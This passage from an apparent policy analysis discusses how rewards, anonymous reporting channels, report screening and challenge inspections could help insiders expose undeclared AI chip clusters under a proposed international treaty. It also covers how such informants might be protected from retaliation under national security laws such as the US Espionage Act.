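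The reports seem to have been fairly honest. Employees whom auditors had found absent on surprise visits were three times as likely to appear in a colleague's report as those found present. Rewards did not make the reports less accurate.

In another experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that financial incentives could discourage reporting in certain contexts. Results like these make it hard to predict whether rewards would increase or decrease reporting about chips. The table below applies three possible effects to the earlier example of 300 insiders who decide independently and each have a 0.1% chance of reporting within a year.

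| Effect of the reward on each insider | Chance per insider | Chance of at least one report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward | 0.1% | 26% |
| Reporting rises by 6.9%, like the number of suits in Dey and colleagues | 0.107% | 27% |
| Reporting triples, roughly as in Butler and colleagues | 0.3% | 59% |
| Reporting falls by a third, as in Fiorin's punishment group | 0.068% | 19% |

Fiorin's result is worrying because insiders at a hidden chip cluster would know that their colleagues might go to prison. But the employees in Fiorin's study were reporting truancy in small communities, for modest payments. Someone who thinks a hidden cluster could help cause a catastrophe may feel less guilty about accepting money, and an award of several million dollars could pay for a new life elsewhere.

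### The British case against paying

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. According to Butler and colleagues, who support rewards, the regulators incorrectly claimed that there was no empirical evidence that payments led to more or better disclosures. Dyck and colleagues had already published their healthcare comparison by then, although it was much weaker evidence than the later study of appeals court decisions.

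Some of the regulators' other arguments have held up better. The regulators pointed out that American programmes paid only a small number of whistleblowers and did nothing for the rest. The SEC still rewards only a tiny fraction of the people who send it tips. A programme that offered only awards would leave most honest informants uncompensated for what they lose by reporting.

They also worried about malicious or opportunistic reports. The evidence from Dey and colleagues and from Fiorin is fairly reassuring about the average report, but a few persistent senders can still create a lot of work. Two people sent nearly half of the SEC's tips in fiscal year 2025. Suing under the False Claims Act requires time and legal fees, which probably discourages weak claims, whereas anyone can fill in an online form for free.

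Another objection was that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. This matters less for a chip inspectorate. If an informant reports 200 servers in a particular basement, inspectors can go and count them, whatever the informant's motives. The objection would matter more if the chips were gone and the informant's word were the only evidence.

The regulators also feared that rewards would encourage people to let wrongdoing continue until reporting it would pay more, or even to entrap others. Good evidence on this is scarce, because people who delay for money are unlikely to admit it.

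Britain has since moved towards paying informants in some areas. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme that offers informants 15 to 30% of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The tax scheme copies the American model, but it is too recent to show whether that model works in Britain.

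### From companies to smugglers and governments

Evidence from corporate fraud is a reasonable guide to what might happen at a large American server maker. An employee there has a salary to lose, can go to court, and can expect the US government to pay a reward it has promised. The evidence is less useful for predicting how members of a small group of smugglers would act if they are relatives or old friends, because each would be betraying the others personally and might fear violence.

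In an experiment reviewed by Butler and colleagues, participants played firms and officials who could agree on illegal bribes (Abbink and Wu, 2017). Amnesty and rewards for whistleblowers strongly deterred bribery between people who dealt with each other only once, but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. A smuggling ring that has sold servers through the same broker for years is more like the repeated case.

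In experiments on illegal price-fixing, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) found that a reward for the first person to report led to many reports and strongly deterred cartels. Each cartel member had to worry that another would report first. Chip smugglers could have the same worry, especially if they did not know one another well. A rule that pays only the first informant might therefore work better against a loose chain of brokers than against a family business.

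Governments already offer money for information about other governments. Fiorin mentions that in 2020 the United States texted phones in Russia and Iran, promising rewards for information about hackers who interfered in American elections. The messages were part of Rewards for Justice, a programme through which the State Department says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984. One informant received $30 million in 2003 for revealing where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding.

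These payments show that some people will inform on dangerous men for enough money, but not how many of them would have done so anyway or how many others saw an offer and stayed silent. Unlike the appeals court decisions, the payments have no comparison group.

Fear of the consequences is probably the biggest difference between reporting on a company and reporting on a state. In Fiorin's study of school attendance, three-quarters of the employees thought they might face problems for reporting, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the others. The threat of a treason trial should deter people far more than worries about a colleague's reaction.

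### Paying when there is no fine

The American programmes pay awards out of penalties. A treaty body might have no penalty to share, because the violator could be a government that refuses to pay one. Article X of the MIRI draft promises whistleblowers "incentives" but does not specify what they are or who would pay for them.

A US law from 1955 sets a precedent for rewards that do not depend on anyone paying a penalty. Under the law, now called the Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act, the government can pay up to $500,000 for original information about the illegal import, manufacture or export of nuclear weapons or material. When Congress passed the law, $500,000 was worth about $6 million in today's money.

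For chips, member states could pay into a standing fund in advance, perhaps in proportion to their declared computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At $31,000 each, they would be worth about $20 billion. If whistleblowers exposed all of them and received 10% of their value, the fund would owe about $2 billion. Real claims would presumably be much smaller, since inspectors would find many chips in other ways.

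The fund might also recover some of its costs if it received chips taken from violators and rented them out inside a monitored data center. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could make a violator relinquish AI hardware. The draft does not specify who would then own the chips, however, and the state that lost them would probably object to their being used to help pay the person who reported it.

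A fund would still need a rule for setting the size of each award. A committee could decide case by case and reward any useful evidence, such as a ledger that proved a register false. But insiders would then have to take a serious risk without knowing how much they would receive. If awards needed the Executive Council's consensus, the United States or China could also block payment to someone who had exposed its own violation.

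A formula would be more predictable. One option is to pay a share of the value of the hardware that inspectors verify. At 10%, a report that exposed 1,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, worth $31 million, would earn $3.1 million. Another option is to pay a set amount for each size of cluster. The schedule in this table is only an illustration.

| H100-equivalents found | Value at $31,000 each | Award at 10% of value | Example of a fixed schedule |
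| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | $496,000 | $49,600 | $250,000 |
| 100 | $3.1 million | $310,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | $3.1 million | $2 million |
| 10,000 | $310 million | $31 million | $5 million |

A percentage award pays least for small clusters, which satellites and power monitoring cannot find. Suppose an insider at a 16-chip site thinks there is a 50% chance of being paid and would lose $5 million if exposed. With an award of $49,600 and m at zero, reporting makes sense only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5%. The $250,000 award would raise that limit to 2.5%. With either award, a programme for small clusters would depend heavily on secrecy or conscience.

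Tying rewards to the chips' value also gives people a reason to wait. Someone who sees a site grow from 100 chips to 1,000 could earn ten times as much by reporting at the end. A flatter schedule, a cap or a deduction for delay would reduce the temptation. Rewards based on value would also shrink too quickly as chips age, because an old chip loses value much faster than it loses the ability to train a model. Paying a fixed amount per unit of computing power would avoid that.

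Generous fixed awards could make it profitable to stage a violation. The export bill guards against this by taking awards out of the violator's penalty, as IAPS points out, but a treaty fund would lack this safeguard. If it paid $1 million for exposing 16 H100s, a group could buy them for about $500,000, hide them, have a friend report them and make a profit even after losing the chips. An award below the value of the confiscated hardware would make this unprofitable, as long as inspectors did not value cheaply bought broken chips at the full price. The fund could pay more if it checked who had bought the chips and found no link to the informant.

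### When to pay, and whether to pay participants

An award based on verified hardware could be paid much sooner than one that depends on a court case, because inspectors could confirm a cluster's existence in days and the informant would not have to wait for a trial, an appeal and the collection of a fine. In the inequality, this would increase q and remove most of the discount for delay. A modest award could then be more attractive than a much larger one from the SEC or under the False Claims Act.

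Some insiders would need money sooner. A technician might have to leave their job or country before inspectors could safely visit the site. The fund could make a small payment once it had checked the report against other evidence, such as serial numbers or power bills, and pay the rest when inspectors found the chips. The US Justice Department's new fraud pilot also pays early. The more the fund paid before confirmation, the more it would attract people with convincing but false stories like Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi's.

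An honest informant could still go unpaid if the owner moved the chips before inspectors arrived. Paying nothing would be harsh, and might deter other insiders who heard about it. A partial award for documents showing that the cluster had existed would be fairer, although documents are easier to fake than the chips themselves.

The fund would also have to decide whether to pay people who took part in the violation. Excluding them all would rule out many of the best witnesses, including the technician who installed the chips and the accountant who disguised the purchase. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, about a third of the named employees seem to have reported partly to avoid their own legal liability. Such people might value immunity more than an award.

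Paying the person who planned the violation would be harder to defend, and could reward them for creating the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to pay full awards to people who followed orders and offer only reduced punishment to those who gave the orders. However, inspectors may not know who gave the orders until long after they have paid an award.

### Would it look like buying defectors?

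Scher and colleagues are unsure about paying whistleblowers. In their notes on the research restrictions, they suggest that states could offer whistleblowers asylum and financial incentives. But in their notes on Article X, they warn that people may see payment as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". This could make the treaty harder to negotiate, since the United States and China would both be agreeing to let an outside body pay their engineers for secrets.

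The comparison with defectors is reasonable. In 1953, during the Korean War, the United States offered $100,000 to the first pilot to deliver a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. The plan was an act of war. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, landed one in South Korea that September and received the money, but he said he had never heard of the offer, so it isn't clear that the reward achieved anything.

A treaty could make awards look less like a rival government buying informants if every member agreed in advance that its own citizens could claim them, and the Coalition Technical Body paid them from a common fund. Equal rates might still seem unfair, because $3.1 million is many more years of wages for a technician in China than for one in California. Beijing could argue that the scheme put more pressure on its people.

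Calling the payment "compensation" rather than a reward might help. The fund could replace lost salary and cover moving costs, which would protect informants from poverty without offering them a large reward. This would also suit the people in Fiorin's survey who approved of reporting but not of reporting for money. It would do less to attract someone with no moral interest in reporting, such as a broker who sells smuggled chips for a living.

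Other rewards might avoid the stigma. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, in companies' internal reporting programmes. These rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them at least as much as cash. An informant who did not want the money could therefore ask the fund to give it to charity. This is less certain to persuade someone who is about to lose their income.

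A job could be more useful than money to a scientist or engineer. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful work. A similar programme could find jobs for informants whom the industry would no longer employ. The 1955 American law also allowed foreign informants and their immediate families to settle in the United States, which may matter more than money to someone in danger at home.

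Public recognition costs almost nothing, and Butler and colleagues' experiment with smiling faces suggests that some people value it when the public understands the harm. But an informant who is still at risk cannot be recognized publicly, and may have to remain anonymous for life.

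## How would a protected channel carry a report from an insider to an inspection?

Suppose a technician installs 40 servers, each with eight H100 chips, in a warehouse, then learns that the warehouse isn't on the chip register. The technician's report would have to reach the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), persuade its readers, and bring inspectors to the building before the owner could empty it. The owner should not be able to work out who reported it. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the 320 chips would take about 37 days to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP.

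Article X of the draft would also have each state set up a domestic reporting channel that works with the CTB's. Scher and colleagues do not specify how either channel would be designed.

### First contact online

Many newsrooms already run anonymous online channels, often with SecureDrop, free software maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. A source installs the Tor Browser, which relays traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single volunteer can see both who is connecting and to which site. The source then opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page, which is reachable only through Tor, and receives a random codename of several words. The source does not have to give a name, email address or telephone number. The server encrypts whatever the source uploads, and in the standard set-up journalists decrypt it on an offline computer. The source can log back in with the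 codename to read replies and answer questions.

An inspectorate could copy this Tor-based system cheaply. Anyone with a private computer could use it, including a truck driver unknown to the inspectors. A government that seized the server would find no record of the source's network address, because Tor hides the address from the server too.

But the system can't help someone already under close watch. Baker and colleagues point out that Tor and similar tools don't protect people who may be on camera or whose computers may have a backdoor. Using Tor can also attract attention. In December 2013, a Harvard student used it to email a hoax bomb threat to avoid an exam. Tor hid what he was doing, but the FBI identified him because the university's records showed that he had connected to Tor from the campus network shortly before the emails arrived. A technician in China would also have to get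 around network filters that block Tor's public entry points.

### A building that many employees visit

Baker and colleagues therefore prefer that the inspecting side meet insiders in person. It would secure a building near the company's offices, and the agreement would require the company to send relevant employees there regularly for short visits. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length would not reveal whether an employee had reported something.

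The visit would also let employees check what their employer had declared about their work, so nobody would have to decide beforehand to become a whistleblower.

Some declarations contain secrets, such as training code or how a company divides its computing power among projects. Baker and colleagues suggest loading these declarations onto a personal computer at the site. One representative from each side would supervise the employee, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors could take away only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They could use it to check that the company had shown its employee the same declaration it had given them. A chip register needs less protection from inspectors, because the CTB would already have a copy under Article V.

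The two sides would also agree on what employees could disclose. They might allow employees to describe the suspected violation in enough detail to investigate it, but forbid copying models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. This limit suits chip monitoring because inspectors mainly need an address, a quantity and a date. It works less well at a military site, where the address itself may be secret.

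Baker and colleagues add that a company could ask its employees afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. This would discourage spying by inspectors, but it would also give a security officer an excuse to question every visitor, and the technician would have to lie convincingly. Inspectors would also need to search visitors for recording devices, since an employer could order employees to record their conversations.

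| Threat | Online submission | Routine visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer monitors the office network | Protects an insider who uses a private device elsewhere | Protect |
| Spyware on the insider's own computer | Does not protect | Protect |
| State watches the insider's movements | Protects only if the insider can get online unobserved | Protect, because many colleagues make the same trip |
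| State blocks access | Filters may do this quietly | Inspectors notice when visitors stop coming |
| State omits an insider from its staff list | Still works | May miss the insider entirely |
| Flood of false reports | Vulnerable | Number of visitors limits the flood |

The staff time required depends on how many employees have to make visits. If 300 employees each made four visits a year, and each visit took 90 minutes including travel, the company would lose 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time employee's working time. For 100,000 employees, roughly the workforce of TSMC or Amazon Web Services, the same schedule would use the working time of more than 300 full-time employees. Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant employees, and accept that this could miss some witnesses.

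A dishonest company could leave those witnesses off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, ask visitors questions that someone in their job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of people in each role looked normal. Impostors could also report the deception.

These checks work best for a known AI developer. An undeclared warehouse would have no declared staff to send, so the visiting programme would have to include contractors who install or repair servers for many customers, because they might see a hidden site while working. Reporting would also be slow, because with one visit every three months the technician would wait about six weeks on average. By then, the warehouse could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP. An online channel would still be necessary for urgent reports and for people outside the programme.

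### Who gets to read the report?

The technician might worry more about what the CTB would do with the report. Paragraph 2 of Article X requires the CTB to protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when "strictly necessary". But under paragraph 4 it must give the United States and China all the information it receives, and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If the technician worked in China, the CTB would apparently have to send the report to Beijing.

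A lawyer could try to reconcile the paragraphs by arguing that a name isn't relevant to whether a state has complied. The paragraph on sharing does describe its purpose as supporting the two countries' verification. Even if that argument succeeded, the rest of the report could identify its author. If the technician described the day the servers arrived, and only five people had been there, the security service would have only five suspects.

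Scher and colleagues don't discuss this conflict in their notes on the article. They explain the sharing rule by predicting that both powers will insist on reaching their own conclusions. They also write that the CTB must convince intelligence services that sharing information carries little risk for their methods. Requiring the CTB to share information unfiltered makes that harder too. If India had a source inside a Chinese data center, it would hesitate to give the source's information to a body that had to pass it to China.

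The clause may not be essential, since another version of *Article X*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same whistleblower protections but no rule about passing everything to the two powers. That version doesn't explicitly stop the treaty body from sharing reports, though, so an insider would still want a clearer promise that it won't.

One fix would be for a separate office to handle reports and identities. The CTB would receive only a summary, such as "at least 100 H100-equivalents at this address, seen by a person with direct access". It could pass this on unfiltered because it would never have had the insider's name or the details that could reveal it. The office could encrypt the insider's identity so that three officials nominated by different countries had to combine their keys to decrypt it, perhaps when the insider was due an award or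 needed asylum.

Governments might suspect such an office of inventing reports. To reassure them, the office could publish a hash of each sealed report when it arrived, so that auditors could later confirm that the report was written before the inspection.

The summary could still warn the accused government that inspectors were interested in a building. The office might have to withhold it from that government until the inspection began, while sending it to the other government immediately. Although this exception would help each government when the other was accused, both might find it harder to accept than secrecy about names, because it would work against them when they were accused themselves.

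Scher and colleagues cite "originator control" in their notes on research restrictions. Under this principle, an intelligence agency can't pass on information it receives from another agency without that agency's permission. A treaty could give insiders the same right over information that might identify them.

#### Linking national and international channels

The draft's domestic channels create a similar problem. They would work well if a company was hiding chips from its government, but if the government was hiding them, the channel would deliver the report to the violator. The technician might not know which was the case.

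"Interoperable" should therefore mean that the domestic channel automatically forwards reports to the international office, but the office doesn't automatically share its reports with the domestic channel. The domestic channel could give each person a receipt code to check with the office. If the office had no matching record, the person would know that somebody had blocked the report and could send it to the office directly.

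A similar link could help with today's export controls. Malaysian law protects people who report to a Malaysian agency but not those who go first to BIS. A joint form could send the report to both at the same time. Malaysia might have to amend its law to ensure that it protected people who used the form, and the form would need to let them leave out the Malaysian agency if they suspected its officers of helping the smugglers.

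### Proof that the insider has access

Anyone can claim to have seen forty servers, so the office could first ask questions that an outsider would struggle to answer, such as how the servers are cooled or which contractor supplied the racks. Serial numbers would be better evidence, because inspectors could check them against the manufacturer's sales records and chip registers. If the manufacturer had sold the chips but no register listed them, the discrepancy would not depend on the technician's honesty.

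An H100 has a unique built-in key that it can use to sign messages. The office could send the technician a random number and ask for a copy signed by one of the chips, which would prove recent access to that chip. But the server might log the request, and the signature would not show where the chip was.

Better proof often puts the source in more danger. In 2017 journalists at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked National Security Agency report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

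Before using a detail, the office could ask how many people know it. It should never show a document to the accused organisation, and should avoid asking for a photograph if a street address would be enough. If a cluster has three servers and three employees, almost any detail could identify the source.

### Sorting a thousand reports

Suppose the CTB receives 1,000 reports about one country in a year, of which 20 are true. Its staff screen them for specific and consistent details, and forward 90% of the true reports and 5% of the 980 false ones. That makes 18 true reports and 49 false ones, so a forwarded report has a 27% chance of being true, compared with 2% before screening.

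The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one party's territory. If inspectors chose 20 of the 67 forwarded reports at random, they would find about five violations. They could find more by grouping reports about the same building and then checking each site against other records.

The next table continues the example with two assumptions. First, 80% of the true reports but only 20% of the false ones match a discrepancy in chip sales, registers or transfer notices. Second, power data and satellite images are consistent with 90% of the remaining true reports and half of the remaining false ones.

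| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After screening | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After checking chip records | 14.4 | 9.8 | 60% |
| After checking power data and images | 13.0 | 4.9 | 73% |

About 18 reports remain, which is within the limit, and inspectors would find about 13 violations instead of five. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If a state had falsified both its register and its power records, two checks would fail together. As the Curveball case showed, several sources that seem to agree may share the same error.

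The process would also lose seven true reports, so it would be better to use the checks to rank reports than to discard those that fail one. A report from a small site, for example, might fail the power check because the site was small.

A precise address makes ordinary data, such as electricity bills, much more useful. The chips in the technician's warehouse would draw about 224 kilowatts, which is far too little to stand out in a national search, but a sudden rise of that size would be obvious in one building's bills. Inspectors could ask the state for records from the whole district, or have states supply such data routinely. They should not ask for that building's bills alone, because the request would reveal their suspicion.

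A hostile government could also arrange the kind of flood of false reports that Rotblat feared. At the same 5% error rate, 450 of another 9,000 false reports would pass the first screening. The office could prioritize reports made in person, where it knows that the reporter is a real employee, and online reports with serial numbers it can check. It should still read the others, because an insider with no documents may be telling the truth.

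### Should one report wait for another?

Several employees may know about the warehouse, but each may be afraid to be the only one who speaks. For people in that position, *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes an independent agent who keeps each allegation secret until a set number have been made against the same person, then forwards them together. The paper is mainly about sexual harassment but also discusses whistleblowing.

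People who place an allegation in an escrow don't know whether it is the first. This makes it safer to go first. It also makes matching allegations more credible, because others may copy a public complaint but can't copy an allegation they don't know about unless they have colluded.

But some true allegations might stay in escrow forever because no second witness comes forward. Ayres and Unkovic would let people withdraw their allegations and report directly. They consider escrows most useful when people would otherwise report too little and when more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

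For chips, this makes the size of the operation important. Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance of reporting directly in a year, but a 0.5% chance of using an escrow that requires two reports. With n insiders who decide independently, and a chance p that each makes a deposit, the probability of at least two deposits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The escrow would raise the chance of a usable report from 26% to 44% with 300 insiders, but lower it from 3% to 1% with 30. A small cluster could easily have only one insider willing to talk, so waiting for a second would be a mistake there.

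The agent would also need a rule for deciding when allegations match. Ayres and Unkovic worry about pairing a serious allegation with a minor one, because the person who made the serious allegation could be as exposed as if nobody else had reported. Chip reports are easier to match because the agent can compare building addresses. If one person reported forty servers at an address and another reported ten, inspectors would still have good reason to visit. A discrepancy in sales records could also count as the second report, so a lone insider would not have to wait for a colleague to report.

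A security service that suspected somebody had made a deposit in an escrow could test this by adding a matching one about its own site. If inspectors then arrived, the service would know that an earlier deposit existed. It might not need this test if the CTB ran the escrow, because the unfiltered sharing rule would seem to require the CTB to show both governments each deposit as soon as it arrived.

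Requiring several accusers can also backfire. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models someone in power who decides whether to abuse each of several people and faces a heavy penalty if convicted. After abusing one person, the abuser has more reason to leave the others alone. A victim should therefore expect the others to have nothing to report, but wants to report only if they report too. As a result, reports can be almost worthless as evidence, and the probability of abuse can be high. One remedy in the model is a lighter penalty.

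Colleagues in one warehouse all see the same servers, so the model doesn't fit them well. It is more useful as a warning about a state that spreads its chips over many sites with one witness at each. If the CTB acted only on matched reports, spreading chips this way would be an obvious way to hide them.

### What an inspection gives away

Even if the technician's report stays secret, the owner will see the inspectors arrive. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem. A monitor can report an agent's wrongdoing to a principal, who can intervene against it. The agent threatens to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

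An owner's threat to punish employees if inspectors come is highly effective when inspections happen only after a report, because employees know they will be safe if they keep quiet. If inspectors sometimes come without a report, an owner who carries out the threat will punish some employees who said nothing. Silence then protects employees less, and the owner loses more employees who were loyal.

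The table illustrates this for an owner who initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an employee has reported the site. The third column shows the owner's estimate of that chance after an inspection. The last column shows how much reporting changes the employee's chance of being punished if the owner punishes the employee after every inspection.

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance without a report | Owner's suspicion after an inspection | Added risk from reporting |
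| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 80 percentage points |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 70 points |
| 40% | 10% | 17% | 30 points |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 60 points |

The inspectorate can therefore protect sources by ignoring some good reports or by making more visits that no report prompted. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest starting with a weak response to complaints, so that people dare to make them, and then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. Moving from the third row to the fourth would do this, because inspectors would follow up twice as many reports while the owner's suspicion after an inspection stayed at 17%.

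Ignoring 60% of credible reports would be hard to defend if the chips might help cause a catastrophe. Extra inspections are more attractive, but they are hard to fit into the MIRI draft. If a country had 200 plausible hiding places, visiting 10% of them at random would use the country's entire annual limit of 20 inspections. The treaty could allow a separate number of random inspections in warehouses, factories and other buildings with large power supplies. A lottery could select the sites, with a secret rule that gave reported buildings better odds.

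At declared data centers, inspectors would already be on site under Article VII. They could use a normal inventory check to follow up a report about an unlisted server room, and nobody outside the team would need to know why they had chosen that day.

Inspectors can also reveal by their behavior at the site that an insider made a report. If they walk straight to a locked door behind a row of shelves, the owner will know that somebody told them about it. They should search the rooms in a fixed order and interview everyone, including the technician, for the same length of time and with the same questions. The inspection request should name the building but give no other details from the report.

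Owners can also set traps to identify insiders who report. A manager who suspects ten employees could tell each of them about a different building and wait to see which building inspectors visit. Checking power and sales data before acting would expose most of these false leads. Inspecting decoy buildings along with the real target would make it harder for the manager to tell who reported, but each decoy could use up one of the year's inspections. With three decoys for every real target, 20 inspections would cover only five reports.

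### Can the accused state stop the inspection?

The MIRI draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, so either of the council's two initial members could veto an inspection of itself or of an ally, even if the technician had followed the reporting procedure correctly.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse its voting rule. Under the Convention, a requested challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. The rule has had little testing because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

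The consensus requirement is meant to make the agreement acceptable to powerful states. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. A state might refuse to join if its rival could send inspectors into one of its military bases. They also expect each power to keep using its own intelligence, so the other side would still have some information after a veto.

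The other version of *Article X* requires only a majority of the council. If the council had two members, both would still have to agree, but with five, three could approve an inspection over the accused state's objection.

Excluding the accused from the vote would work even with two members. The United States and China could then each order an inspection in the other country, and the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would stop either from doing this constantly. The 1987 INF Treaty similarly let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites during the first three years, without a council's approval. The MIRI draft's consensus rule adds a second safeguard against harassment, but it also lets a violator block an inspection of itself.

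An accused state could use up the yearly limit of 20 inspections by asking a friendly government to request pointless ones early in the year and then approving them all. Giving each requesting country its own allowance would prevent this.

#### The first 24 hours

Once the council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to give access. Forty servers would fit in one large lorry, so the owner could remove them in that time. The draft allows surveillance of the site during those hours and lets officials from a member state search departing people and vehicles, but this would help only if the officials were already nearby.

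An accused state could get much more warning than the official 24 hours. If it sat on the council, it would hear about the site when the council discussed it. A country that first used the draft's dispute procedure would have to notify the accused state, which could take five days to clarify. To protect the evidence and the source, observers should reach the perimeter before the accused government learns the address. The state would then still have 24 hours to prepare for inspectors, but it could not drive the servers away unseen.

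The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. The draft envisages agreeing on a standing list in advance, which would be reasonable because a government might fear spies. If the state could reject people after hearing about a particular inspection, it would have another way to delay.

#### If the state refuses

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation and presume that the state is breaking the rules. This presumption would be harder to apply to a veto on the MIRI council, because the draft gives members a legal right to veto.

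A veto could also make a false report more dangerous. Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" when they have credible evidence of prohibited activity. These can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. If nobody could inspect the technician's warehouse, a rival government might have to decide whether to attack based on a report it couldn't check. Making inspections easier would help expose violations and would also protect states that had been falsely accused.

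### Telling the insider what happened

After sending the report, the technician would want to know whether anyone had read it. The technician could log in to the online system with the codename to see a receipt and any further questions. Someone in the visiting programme could receive the receipt and questions at the next routine visit. Neither method would require the office to send a message that an employer might intercept.

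The office should not announce the date of an inspection, even to the insider, who could be working for the accused government or, if honest, could behave differently in the days before it. After the inspection, the office could tell the insider whether inspectors had confirmed the report, as long as this didn't reveal how they had checked it. The codename could also let the insider claim a reward without giving a name at the start.

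Feedback would be most useful when inspectors found nothing. If the warehouse was empty, the technician might know when the lorry had left, who had driven it, or that inspectors had searched the wrong floor, so the office should keep the report open for such answers. New cooling equipment and a high electricity bill in an empty warehouse could justify looking for the lorry, though they would not prove that chips had been there.

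## How could a state be stopped from punishing its own citizens for reporting?

Suppose a company owns the warehouse with the 40 unregistered servers and is hiding them from its own government. A technician who reports them is helping that government keep its treaty promises. The country's courts and labour inspectors can order the company to give the technician's job back, and its police can deal with threats. Ordinary employment law could provide most of the protection needed if every member state had such a law and it covered contractors as well as employees.

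If the army owns the warehouse, the police and courts that should protect the technician belong to the state that is breaking the treaty, and that state's secrecy laws probably make the report a crime. A right to sue for back pay would do little for a technician in prison. No arms control treaty in force solves this problem, though Article X of the MIRI draft tries to.

An insider often can't tell whether the state is behind a violation. A private company may be running the servers under a secret military contract, or a provincial official may be shielding the company without the national government's knowledge. Protection should therefore not depend on the insider guessing correctly.

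### What Article X promises

Paragraph 2 of the article covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, public officials and others who "in good faith" provide "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Scher and colleagues say a protected report can concern, among other things, concealed chips, undeclared data centers, false declarations, and any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. A defence ministry might worry that this last category would protect an employee who reported almost any weapon on the basis of an alarming theory.

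The word "credible" is risky for the technician because someone else will decide later whether the information was credible. Many employment laws instead protect people who reasonably believed their report when they made it. That test would be safer for an honest witness who saw forty servers arrive but did not know that the army had declared them.

The draft also protects "Associated Persons", meaning relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the report. This could include a friend who lent the technician a phone. The friend's right to asylum is less clear, because the asylum clause mentions only whistleblowers "and their families".

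The list of forbidden retaliation covers measures an employer might take, such as dismissal, demotion and blacklisting. It also covers measures taken mainly by governments, including criminal prosecution, visa cancellation, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. It ends with "other adverse measures", so a government could not get around the ban by inventing a new punishment.

A government could still arrest the technician for something else, such as tax fraud. US law deals with a similar problem, in which a federal agency dismisses a whistleblower and claims the reason was poor work. Under section 1221(e) of title 5 of the US Code, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the decision, and suspicious timing can be enough. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A treaty could apply this rule to prosecutions,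 though somebody independent would need to see the evidence.

Article X of the draft voids any nondisclosure agreement that would prevent a protected report. But nondisclosure agreements are contracts, and the technician is mainly threatened by prosecution under a criminal statute. The draft deals with statutes only indirectly, by counting criminal action as retaliation. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is clearer, because its duty to report explicitly overrides national security law.

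### How American law would treat the report

An engineer who told the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that the US military was running 5,000 undeclared H100s at a particular base could be prosecuted under the *Espionage Act*. Under 18 U.S.C. § 793, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person "not entitled to receive it" can go to prison for ten years, even if the information isn't classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly enough to include military establishments and related preparations, so the location of the base's computers would very likely qualify.

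The engineer could also face a much more serious charge under 18 U.S.C. § 794, which applies to anyone who passes defense information "directly or indirectly" to a foreign government or one of its citizens. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer intended the disclosure to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that it would. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death in limited circumstances, such as when the disclosure directly concerns nuclear weapons or war plans.

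The MIRI draft makes this charge easier to bring. Because the CTB must pass everything it receives to both great powers, an American who has read the treaty has reason to believe the report will reach Beijing. The engineer's good motives might not help. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a defence magazine, and rejected the argument that the law covered only traditional spying.

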